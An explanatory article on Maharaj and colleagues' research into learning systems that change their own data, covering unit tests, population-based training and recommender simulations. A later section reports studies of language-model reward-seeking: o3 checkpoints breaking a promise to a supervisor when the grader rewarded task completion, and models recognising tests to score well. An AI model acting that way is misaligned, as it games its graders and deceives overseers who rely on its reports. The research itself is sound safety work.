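# Tegan Maharaj on feedback loops and incentives in deployed machine learning

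## What is Maharaj's argument about learning systems that change their own data?

Tegan Maharaj is a machine learning researcher at HEC Montréal, a business school, and Mila, an artificial intelligence institute in Quebec. Maharaj argues that a learning system deployed among people changes the data it later receives. When such a system's score improves, the usual performance measures do not show whether it predicts better or has changed the people whose behaviour it predicts. The argument applies to both news recommenders and hospital risk scores.

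Maharaj studied biology and computer science at Bishop's University and earned a doctorate in computer engineering at Polytechnique Montréal, according to HEC Montréal's staff profile, *Tegan Maharaj*. Maharaj then spent four years as an assistant professor at the University of Toronto before returning to Montréal. In a Mila profile, also titled *Tegan Maharaj*, Maharaj describes an interest in "what goes into" deep models, which includes the data, the task design, the loss function, and the society in which people use the model, with its incentives, norms and biases. Much of Maharaj's applied work concerns climate, ecology and epidemics, fields where people often act on forecasts.

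### What the theory takes for granted

A model learns from examples. Each example pairs an input x (a photograph, say, or a record of what a user has read) with an outcome y (the species of the bird in the photograph, or the article the user clicked). The model f turns x into a prediction ŷ, and a loss function turns the gap between ŷ and y into a number. A common choice is the mean squared error over n examples:

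L = (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, its parameters, to bring the loss down.

A low loss on old examples matters only if it carries over to new ones. Maharaj (2022), in *Generalizing in the Real World with Representation Learning*, the doctoral thesis that states the argument most fully, sets out when it should. Suppose all examples come from one underlying distribution p. The quantity of interest is then the true risk, the expected loss over the whole of p:

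R(f) = Eₚ[L(f(x), y)]

Nobody has all of p, so practitioners estimate the loss over p by averaging the loss over the examples they have. The estimate is good if the examples are independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d."), meaning that no example influences another and all come from the same p. Maharaj names another assumption that people state less often, representativeness, which means that the examples must fairly reflect the population that matters. As a standard safeguard, researchers hold back a test set until training is over, but the score on it is also unbiased only if the i.i.d. assumptions hold.

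In the formula for the true risk, f appears in the loss but not in p, which amounts to assuming that the model doesn't affect the data. That is about right for bird photographs, since labelling a picture of a sparrow doesn't affect sparrows, but it is doubtful from the start for news articles.

### Shift from outside and shift from the model

Distributional shift is a change over time in the pattern of data that a model receives. The probability of an input and an outcome together is P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), and either factor can change. A change in P(x), called covariate shift, means that different inputs arrive. A change in P(y | x), called concept shift, means that the same input leads to a different outcome.

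Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, illustrate covariate shift and concept shift with content recommendation. An outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, so the readership changes (covariate shift). A reader who has seen a fake news story tends to find it more believable afterwards, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They say the reader's interest in such content presumably grows too (concept shift), but this is an inference, because the psychological work they cite measured belief rather than clicks.

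Neither kind of shift has to be caused by the model. For example, a crash predictor trained on summer driving will face unfamiliar data when it snows. Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) is the part of the change that the model's own predictions or actions cause. Whether a change counts as ADS depends on whether it would have happened without the model. This is often hard to establish, because a log of departing users looks much the same whether they left because the recommender bored them or because a rival site opened.

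Other researchers make the same distinction in different terms. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) separates arbitrary shifts from "endogenous" ones, which a deployed prediction model causes, and notes that researchers have recently studied the endogenous kind more thoroughly. It also distinguishes between cases that the term ADS groups together, such as changing a user's opinion and changing what happens to that user, or feedback effects that are immediate and those that take time to reach the data.

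### The argument in steps

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case runs roughly like this:

1. People respond to what a model predicts or shows them.
2. The data that arrive later therefore depend partly on the model.
3. Standard theory, through the i.i.d. assumptions, supposes that they do not.
4. A performance metric fixes an end, such as accurate prediction, and leaves open which means of reaching it are acceptable.
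5. A model can therefore score well by way of a change that its designers did not want, and the score will not reveal it.
6. So someone has to examine how the system behaves, and has to do so before deployment.

The first two premises are hard to dispute for any system that people pay attention to, though they leave open how large the effect is. The third is standard. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a site has 100 users, each of whom clicks one article. The recommender predicts the click correctly for 90% of the 50 users with settled tastes and 60% of the 50 with varied tastes, so its overall accuracy is 75%. That figure could rise to 80% in three ways. A better model could predict correctly for 70% of the varied users. Half of the varied users could leave in frustration while the model stays the same, which would leave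 60 correct predictions out of 75. Or everyone could stay, but the varied users' tastes could narrow until the old model predicts correctly for 70% of them. The designers intended only the first, but overall accuracy doesn't show which of the three happened.

Maharaj suspects that driving users away or altering their interests could even be easier than predicting them well, because human preferences are complicated and people are susceptible to biases such as the illusory truth effect. This is a conjecture, as the thesis does not measure the relative difficulty on a real platform.

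Krueger and colleagues consider it intractable outside toy settings, though possible in principle, to write a metric that penalizes every strategy and side effect the designers dislike. Learning the metric from human feedback looks more promising to them, but a system that people grade can still raise its grade by making them easier to please. They conclude that if metrics are "incomplete specifications", the choice of learning algorithm is also part of the specification, because it affects which routes to a high score the learner will find, and two algorithms with the same data and metric may therefore behave differently.

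The fifth step establishes only that a learner could do better on its objective in an unwanted way. Whether a given learner does so has to be tested, and the 2020 paper uses "unit tests" for this, which are very simple environments built to expose the behaviour.

In the sixth step, Maharaj contrasts examination in advance with a habit of "try first, ask questions later", and calls that habit potentially "dangerous to the point of being unethical". The thesis cites harms that careless deployment has already caused, including discrimination in automated hiring and in predictions of reoffending. Maharaj puts better theory of how models generalize and better specification of tasks first, with testing before release as a backup in case those two fail.

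This last step is awkward because if the problem lies in data that exist only once the model is in use, checking against existing records won't find it. A test before deployment needs a simulated environment that reacts to the model, and its results can only be as reliable as the simulation is realistic. Maharaj openly accepts the need for simulation, which is why the thesis recommends simulated environments alongside unit tests.

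### When influence is the purpose

One could object that this argument treats changing the data as a defect, when it is often the purpose of the system. Krueger and colleagues agree, and give the example of an algorithm that alerts drivers to imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted crashes do not happen. This changes the data and makes the predictions wrong, but everyone is better off. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and collecting rewards, designers usually want it to steer the world toward states that yield high rewards.

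On their account, whether ADS is good or bad depends on whether the change serves the system's goal. The collision alert was meant to reduce collisions, so a drop in collisions serves its goal. A news recommender was meant to predict its readers' existing interests, so manipulating those readers does not. This criterion seems right, but the score alone can't show whether a system meets it. Grading the collision alert on plain accuracy counts each crash it prevents as a false alarm, so its score falls as it becomes more useful. The recommender's score can rise while the service gets worse. Someone has to know what the system is for, and according to the fourth premise, the metric does not contain this information.

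A medical case shows how the harm can occur without any such reward. Krueger and colleagues take it from a 2015 paper by Caruana and co-authors on predicting risk in pneumonia patients. The model predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. The pattern in the records was real, but it existed because asthmatics had received more aggressive care. If a hospital had treated them less aggressively because of the prediction, they would have fared worse. The model would then have caused concept shift, a change in outcomes for the same kind of patient.

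The asthma model would not have benefited from such a shift, because its predictions would have become less accurate as patients it rated safe grew sicker. ADS therefore covers two problems that need different remedies. In the hospital, the problem is making accurate predictions when doctors will act on them. Krueger and colleagues cite a 2017 proposal by Schulam and Saria to model the counterfactual directly, by predicting how a patient would do under less aggressive treatment. In the recommender, the predictions may be correct, and the problem is that the shift improves the system's performance. The 2020 paper is mainly about this second problem.

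Maharaj and colleagues also distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to keep those preferences fixed. They often prefer the former, because people should remain free to change their minds when they meet a good argument or new evidence.

### Who contributed what, and when

The idea first appeared in 2019 in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, an abstract for a workshop on safe machine learning by Krueger, Maharaj, Jan Leike and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. They did not yet use the term ADS, and their claim was narrower. A lot of earlier research had dealt with the distributional shift that follows when someone deploys a system trained offline. They pointed out that training a system while it is in use, with a second process that adjusts how it learns, can create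 a hidden incentive to cause a shift.

The 2020 paper by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike named the broader phenomenon ADS and treated the incentive problem as part of it. It also added a vocabulary for incentives and a simulated news recommender. Krueger and colleagues say the term is new but write that they are "far from the first" to study the phenomenon.

Krueger is the first author of both papers. In the thesis, Maharaj claims to have helped define the term ADS, which came out of joint discussions about myopic learners, meaning learners that are supposed to improve only their present score. Maharaj had the ideas of framing the test environments as unit tests and of doing the recommender experiments. Maharaj also helped formalize, code and run those experiments, and wrote most of the passages about them. Maharaj cautions in the thesis that such contributions cannot be cleanly separated from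 those of the other authors.

Maharaj's thesis discusses ADS alongside work on Covid-19 contact tracing, where a model that prevents infections changes the pattern of cases it learned from. It treats both as instances of a wider failure, in which machine learning relies on assumptions about data that do not hold in the real world. Maharaj also writes that a solely technical approach to systems that people build and use on one another is "doomed to failure".

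The thesis appears to be Maharaj's latest full statement of the view. Mila's *Tegan Maharaj* page lists publications up to 2026, and none of their abstracts discusses ADS again. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, by Alan Chan, Maharaj and twenty others, is the most closely related. It names four traits that tend to make a system more agentic, including underspecification, the gap between end and means that the fourth premise depends on. The methods have stayed in use more than the term has. The syllabus of HEC Montréal's *Responsible AI*, a doctoral course that Maharaj was listed to teach in winter 2026, includes both unit-testing and sandboxing, which means trying a model in a realistic simulation.

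## When does a learner exploit its influence on future data?

A recommender that could raise its accuracy by driving away unpredictable users will not necessarily do so. Krueger and colleagues separate the opportunity from the behaviour by defining three properties of an incentive. An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn to show the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner does show the behaviour. An incentive that is present but not revealed is a hidden incentive.

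In the recommender, the incentive to drive users away exists whenever some types of user are easier to predict than others. It may stay hidden from a myopic learner, because a change in the audience improves only later scores. Even if the incentive is revealed, the learner may not pursue it, because working out which articles drive people away could be too hard, or changing the tastes of those who stay could improve its scores more.

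Behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence of whether an incentive is hidden. If a recommender doesn't change its audience, the incentive to do so may be hidden, or it may be revealed to a learner that is too small, undertrained or unlucky to act on it. Krueger and colleagues addressed this by making their unit tests so simple that they could be confident a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it.

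### Why hiding an incentive is fragile

Practitioners routinely hide incentives. Holding back a test set hides the incentive to memorize its answers. Training a recommender offline on old logs has a similar effect, since its recommendations during training can't change the logs. In both cases the incentive still exists, and only the training procedure keeps the learner from acting on it. The behaviour an incentive rewards can still occur by accident when the incentive is hidden.

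An engineer who changes the training procedure may not know that anything depended on that feature. The loss function stays the same, so reviewing the objective would not reveal the change. Krueger and colleagues examine one such change, adding a second learning process around the first. The inner loop is ordinary training. The outer loop selects or adjusts the learners, usually so that people don't have to choose settings by hand.

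Their main example of an outer loop is population-based training (PBT), which Jaderberg and co-authors introduced in 2017. It works like this:

1. Start a population of learners, each with its own parameters and its own hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters).
2. Train each learner separately for T steps, a period called the interval.
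3. Score every learner.
4. Overwrite the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including both parameters and hyperparameters.
5. Change all the hyperparameters slightly at random, then go back to step 2.

Many outer loops choose only hyperparameters, so they indirectly affect a learner's behaviour. PBT copies the parameters themselves, and the behaviour they produce, many times in a single training run.

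### Two unit tests

The reinforcement-learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here an agent plays against its own previous move. These are its rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1/2 on the current step and raises it by 1 on the next, regardless of its other actions. Always cooperating gives a reward of 0 per step, compared with −1/2 for always defecting.

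In this test, a learner that takes the future into account should cooperate, and a myopic one should defect. Defection counts as passing, even though cooperation earns more, because cooperation here stands for any behaviour that gives up some present score to get a more favourable situation later. A recommender that sacrificed a few clicks today to make its users more predictable next month would be doing the same thing.

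The agent cannot observe its last move, and its policy is one number that sets the probability of defecting. The inner loop is REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely when high reward follows them. Krueger and colleagues set its discount rate to zero, so that it counts only the reward at the present step. They also tried versions in which cooperating leaves the present reward unchanged or raises it. An agent can cooperate in those versions without regard for the future, so they give a baseline for telling a real tendency to give up present reward for later reward from noise.

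The supervised-learning test has no inputs. The learner predicts two random numbers, both with mean zero, and its loss is the mean squared error, so the best prediction for the present step is zero for both. One number always has a variance of 1. The other has variance σ², unless the learner's last prediction for the first number was above 0.5, in which case its variance drops to zero. (The paper's introduction and its methods section number the two targets in opposite orders.)

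Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, because 0.5² = 0.25, and removes σ² from it at the next step. Over time, this reduces the total expected error if σ² is greater than 0.25. Ordinary gradient descent should not learn to do this, because the gradient measures how the present loss would change if the prediction changed, and moving the prediction away from zero increases that loss on average. A learner fails to the extent that it predicts above 0.5 anyway.

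### Results

Without an outer loop, the learners passed both tests, almost never acting on hidden incentives. Adding population-based training (PBT) as an outer loop, without changing the loss or rewards, often made learners in large populations fail. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma. Failure became more common as populations grew and as the intervals between PBT steps shortened. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that happens to invest in the future, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy it.

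Learners failed even when the PBT interval was a single step (T = 1). This is surprising at first, because PBT scored each learner only on the last step of the interval. If the failures arose because the outer loop optimized over a longer horizon than the inner loop, a one-step interval should have prevented them. Krueger and colleagues therefore proposed two causes and ran a control experiment for each.

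The first is a longer selection horizon. They replaced PBT with a second copy of REINFORCE as the outer loop, which adjusted the learners to maximize the sum of their rewards over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, which is expected if the outer loop was responding to the delayed benefit. An outer loop other than PBT can therefore also reveal the incentive.

The second cause is a correlation between present and past actions. An agent that cooperates now has probably been cooperating for a while, so it is probably also collecting the benefit of its last move. The reward table shows how strong the correlation has to be. Let a be the fraction of cooperative moves that follow cooperation, and b the fraction of defections that follow cooperation. The average reward is then a − 1 for cooperating and b − 1/2 for defecting, so cooperating looks better whenever

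a − b > 1/2

An agent trained with myopic REINFORCE alone samples each move separately, with nearly the same probability as the last, so a and b are almost equal and defection appears better by 1/2. PBT compares different learners. A steady cooperator has a = 1 and a steady defector has b = 0, so the cooperator earns 1/2 more on any single step, even though cooperating on that step only lowers its reward for that step.

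An example from the paper's appendix shows the copying at work. Five agents have all been cooperating, there is no inner loop, and T = 1. Agent A1 switches to defecting. Krueger and colleagues describe the first two steps below and write that the cycle then repeats. The reward table in fact implies something slightly different, and more favourable to their point:

| Step | A1 | A2 | A3 to A5 | Copying at the end of the step |
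|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | A1 onto A2 |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | A2 onto A1 |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | A3 onto A1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | A3 onto A1 (no change) |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | A3 onto A2 |
| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | A3 onto A2 (no change) |
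| 7 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | |

A new defector scores best for one step, while it still benefits from its earlier cooperation. After that it falls behind and the outer loop replaces it. In the real experiments, the inner loop also pushes every learner toward defection at each step, so cooperation persists only if the outer loop intervenes often enough, which fits the finding about short intervals.

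Krueger and colleagues tested correlation without any outer loop by using Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. They again set the discount rate to zero, and the agent chose at random 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. The behaviour persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

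The estimates in those runs fit the condition above. In the failed runs, both actions had an estimated reward of about −0.07, which corresponds to a ≈ 0.93 and b ≈ 0.43, right at the threshold. The agent seems to stay there because an occasional defection after cooperating earns 1/2 and raises the estimate for defecting, but repeated defections then earn −1/2 each and lower it again. In the runs that passed, the estimates were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

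However, the Q-learning failures depended on how the agent started. Krueger and colleagues gave it an artificial memory of defecting twice in a row, for a reward of −1/2, and set its first state to one that follows cooperation. Without this kind of start, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a nominally myopic algorithm can fail because of correlation alone, but the rate of 10 in 30 is weak evidence of how often Q-learning fails this way in ordinary use.

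### How context swapping helps

A learner can benefit from its earlier influence by staying in the environment it influenced, so one remedy is to move it. Krueger and colleagues do this with context swapping, which runs N learners in N copies of the environment. At each step, a learner observes, acts and collects its reward in one copy, then moves to the next on a fixed schedule. If N is larger than the interval T, the outer loop scores each learner before that learner returns to a copy it has already visited.

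In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator still loses 1/2, but the benefit of 1 now goes to whichever learner arrives next. A different learner made the previous move in each learner's environment, so a and b are roughly equal again and defectors score higher by 1/2. The outer loop then selects for the same behaviour as the inner loop. This relies on the copies not influencing one another.

Context swapping reduced unwanted behaviour to near the baseline in both unit tests, and it kept every Q-learning run from settling into cooperation. The exception was PBT with 10 learners and T = 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time, though less than without swapping. Krueger and colleagues don't explain this, but it may be partly due to chance, since a few chance copies of a cooperator can spread through such a small population before selection removes them.

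### From toy tests to real systems

Krueger and colleagues suggest that an algorithm that fails the unit tests is prone to reveal the same kind of incentive elsewhere. Their evidence is limited to one algorithm, PBT, which failed the tests and also led to more ADS in one other environment, a simulated news recommender that they designed. Their remedy, context swapping, did not carry over to the recommender.

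A failed test still proves that a myopic objective does not guarantee myopic behaviour. A pass is much less informative because it applies only to the settings tested. Q-learning would have passed if nobody had tried the unusual starting state, and PBT would look safer to someone who tested only small populations with long intervals. An engineer who later enlarges the population would have to run the test again.

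The tests also reward influence unusually well. The benefit arrives one step later, is twice the reward given up to get it, and goes entirely to the learner that earned it. On a real website, a change in readers' tastes might take months to show and have many causes, so an outer loop that scored its learners every hour would probably select only weakly for influence. It also matters who receives the benefit. If several versions of a recommender serve the same users, each version is affected by how the others change those users, much as in context swapping. A company that assigns each user to one version for the length of a trial recreates the conditions of the unit test, because each version keeps the users it has influenced.

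Language models raise a different difficulty. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post by one of the 2020 paper's authors, considers how to apply the prisoner's dilemma test to them. (HI-ADS stands for "hidden incentives for auto-induced distributional shift".) A system is consequence-blind if it does not act in order to influence its environment. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text, seems likely to produce such a system. But the unit test judges learning algorithms, and a pretrained language model is the finished product of one, so someone must first find a way to give the model the test's goal.

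The post considers two ways of doing this. The first is to describe the goal in a prompt, but a failure would then be hard to interpret and might depend on the wording. The second is to fine-tune the model in the test environment with myopic reinforcement learning. If the model failed after that, the author would regard it as fairly strong evidence that the model is malign, and would advise against deploying it until someone had investigated.

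That interpretation seems too strong unless one can rule out imitation. Human writing contains many examples of people cooperating for a later benefit, and a model might reproduce the pattern without any aim of its own. One commenter calls this a central obstacle to such tests on language models. A reply suggests moving far from the training data, for instance by running the test in an invented language. A model might also recognize the test and behave well because it is being tested, especially since the 2020 paper is probably in its training data. The author suggests using more complex environments to make this less likely, but the tests were originally trusted because they were simple, and added complexity weakens that reason. The post proposes an experiment and reports no results.

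### Reward-seeking in language models

Researchers have recently tested language models for a related problem, aiming at what the grader rewards instead of what the developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Reward-seeking differs from exploiting ADS. The learner in the supervised unit test consists of two numbers and has no beliefs about a grader, yet it can benefit from changing its data. A reward-seeking model can score well with its grader without changing any later data. Both problems are hard to measure because a model can get a good score in the wrong way.

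Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards a certain behaviour and that the user or developer wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies show the behaviour measures how far the model follows the grader. Comparing opposed copies helps rule out the possibility that the documents made the behaviour more likely just by mentioning it.

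They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the job. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents implied that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 9% if they implied that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. On questions of coding style, the later versions also generally sided more with the grader, while their response to other authorities changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between tasks.

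Højmark and colleagues also confirm the worry that models recognize tests. When a prompt set a grader's preference against a user's, some models treated the conflict as a trap and chose the user because they expected that answer to score well. This is one reason the researchers used fine-tuning to change the models' beliefs instead of just stating the preferences in the prompt.

The rise in reward-seeking may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a training-course project, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, so it doesn't refute the o3 result. It does count against assuming that any reinforcement learning will produce the same trend.

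Several researchers are trying to work out when a learner will exploit its influence on future data. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that training on more varied tasks favours reward-seeking, because thinking about the grader can help on every task, while a task-specific trick helps on only one. Its author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task directly does not improve performance through reward-seeking. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a more formal framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

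The second cause in the unit tests has a close parallel in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026). The paper applies the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success, with reward in place of reproductive success. In a small simulated policy, traits became more common during training if they correlated positively with reward and rarer if they correlated negatively. Cooperation under PBT spreads in the same way. Cooperating lowers an agent's reward at that step, but steady cooperators still have higher rewards than steady defectors. Context swapping works by reversing this correlation between cooperation and reward.

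## What does the argument imply for recommender systems and chatbots?

A news recommender judged on its click predictions can do better in two unwanted ways, whereas a unit test gives a learner only one. The recommender can drive away unpredictable readers, and it can narrow the interests of those who stay. Krueger and colleagues add that departures can compound, because a newcomer to the site then either loses interest or finds an artificially uniform community.

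### The simulated news site

They built a small simulation to see whether PBT, the outer loop that made learners fail the unit tests, would also lead a recommender to rely on these unwanted methods. The simulated site has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, which sets how often its members visit, and a level of interest in each type of article. One step goes like this:

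1. A user arrives, more often from a type with high loyalty.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, sees the user's type and chooses which type of article to put at the top.
3. The user clicks on an article. The chance of each click is proportional to e raised to the power of the user type's interest. The network then trains on that click.
4. The user type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article.
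5. The user type's interest in the top article's topic rises by 0.003. The simulation then rescales all of that type's interests to an overall size of 1, so other topics lose a little.

If g is the loyalty of user type x, and W is that type's interest in the recommended topic ŷ, the fourth step is:

new gₓ = gₓ + 0.03 × W(x, ŷ)

A user type's odds of visiting grow exponentially with its loyalty. A type with an interest of 1 in the top article gains 3 points of loyalty over a hundred visits, which multiplies its odds of visiting by e³, or about 20, relative to a type whose loyalty has not changed. Types that visit more often also get more chances to gain loyalty, so one type can crowd out the others even if no learner was selected for that effect.

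Krueger and colleagues ran 20 learners at a time, each on its own copy of the site, and all copies started with the same users. They ran 20 trials with population-based training (PBT), which selected learners on accuracy every 10 steps, and 20 without it, using matching random seeds.

With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. The pattern held in other settings as long as the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

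Under the click rule printed in the paper, no recommender could reach the accuracies above 60% that the paper reports. Even a user type with all its interest in one topic would click on that topic only about 23% of the time, since e/(e + 9) ≈ 0.23. The code presumably made clicks less random than the printed rule does.

### Did PBT select for influence?

The shift alone proves little, because the simulation produces it by design. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that PBT can increase the shift by revealing the incentive. But faster learning could also increase it, because a recommender that learns sooner what each user type likes will put those articles at the top sooner, and loyalty will rise sooner.

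Krueger and colleagues compared learners at equal accuracy. Below about 60% accuracy, learners trained with PBT caused less shift than the others, and above 60% they caused more. They conclude that only fairly strong learners respond to the incentive. The comparison rules out the simplest alternative, that PBT increases shift only by making learners more accurate.

The comparison doesn't rule out an explanation based on timing, because it averages over all the steps of a run, and shift accumulates as a run goes on. Learners trained with PBT pass through low accuracies early, before much shift has accumulated. They then spend more of the run at high accuracy, while users' interests continue to drift. That could produce less shift below the threshold and more above it, even if PBT never selected anything for its influence on users. Accuracy also depends partly on the shift, because an audience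 of one type is easier to predict. A cleaner test would have PBT choose learners by their accuracy on a fixed set of users whom no recommender can change.

Context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment, worked in the unit tests. In the news site environment, it did not noticeably reduce the rate or extent of the shift under PBT, and its main effect was to hinder learning in the runs without PBT. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment. Every copy posed the same problem in the unit tests, but the copies of the news site become different from each other over time, so a learner that has adapted to one audience may give poor recommendations to the next.

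That is plausible, but the failure also fits the timing explanation. With 20 learners and an interval of 10 steps, PBT scores each learner before it returns to a site it has already influenced. If the extra shift had come from learners benefiting from their own influence, swapping would probably have removed at least some of it.

In the thesis, Maharaj states the result more firmly, saying it shows that systems pick up on these incentives. But Maharaj also lists the "very minimal environment" as a limitation and says a larger or real-world experiment would make the case better. The joint paper calls the simulation extremely crude and explicitly does not claim that hidden incentives are entirely or even mostly to blame for fake news and filter bubbles. The simulation is best read as showing how the problem could arise, and it does not estimate how often that happens.

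### Estimating preference shifts before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to estimate, before a recommender is released, how it would change users' preferences. They use logs of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose to train a model of how preferences change, which requires an assumption about how preferences turn into choices. They then simulate the same users under the new recommender and compare the result with "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be particularly harmful. One such baseline is no change. Another is the change that would follow if the recommender showed items at random, which they use as a stand-in for having no recommender.

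They tested this on simulated users, with one recommender that considered only immediate engagement and another that planned ahead. They also trained a version of the second with a penalty for departing from the safe shifts. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences:

| Recommender | Preferences users came to have | Preferences they started with | Preferences under random recommendations |
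|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender achieved the highest engagement, but its users came to choose things they would earlier have found worthless. An ordinary metric that measures only engagement would rank this system best. The myopic recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. This matters for Maharaj's argument because it shows that a learner can shift preferences substantially without planning to. Making a recommender myopic may therefore reduce the problem but leave much of it in place.

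The penalized recommender's high scores in the last two columns are expected, because its training rewarded exactly those quantities. The more informative result is that its engagement was about 30% lower than the unpenalized long-horizon system's. The paper describes this loss as slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

The choice of baseline is also debatable. Like Krueger and colleagues, Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that keeps preferences fixed. Their random baseline avoids this, but a random feed is an odd way to model how people would develop if left alone.

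The experiment also made manipulation unusually rewarding. Carroll and colleagues gave their simulated users regions of preference space where choices were less random, and they acknowledge that real settings may not reward manipulation in this way. Their learned model also gave worryingly high estimates. When they trained the unpenalized long-horizon system on users simulated by that model, the model estimated the sum of the system's three scores at 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. The model still ranked the penalized system higher, so it could help a company choose between two recommenders, but it would be less reliable for deciding whether either was safe enough to release.

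### Do real feeds change their users?

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Field experiments have since measured some of the effects of feeds on people's attitudes.

The most relevant study for ADS is *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026). In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. It had no significant effect on party allegiance or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party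 and the opposing one.

Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, which they kept following after the switch. Among participants whose feeds the researchers could record, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for those newly switched to the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. This looks like ADS on a real platform, because past recommendations changed whom people followed, and those choices affected the later feed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the researchers could not observe.

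If such effects persist, they may help explain some earlier null results. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and detected no effect on political attitudes. Such an experiment can miss any influence the algorithmic feeds had before they were replaced.

Other experiments changed the ranking itself. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people in five treatment groups, while a control group kept the normal ranking. The study followed 9,386 participants for six months around the 2024 US election. Some of the new rankings promoted posts likely to appeal across party lines, and another added news from credible sources. Taken together, the new rankings reduced an index of affective polarization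 by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between feelings toward the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points. This effect is small, but the gap has widened by an average of only 0.6 points a year in recent decades. Stray and colleagues compare their result with the 2.1-point change found in a ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and co-authors. They found no effect on well-being or news knowledge in their own study.

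*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that comes closer to the feedback loop in the 2020 simulation. In it, personalization combined with rewards for engagement made audiences more polarized and their reading more extreme.

These experiments give good evidence that feeds can change their users, although the effects are modest and differ between platforms and outcomes. This doesn't establish that the algorithm gains by changing them. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, engagement and opinions changed together, but one need not have caused the other. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed, so people may have engaged more simply because the posts were more appealing. To show that the algorithm gained from its influence,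 researchers would have to find that, given the same posts, the changed users were easier to predict or engage than they would have been without the change. Neither of the two large 2026 experiments reports this comparison.

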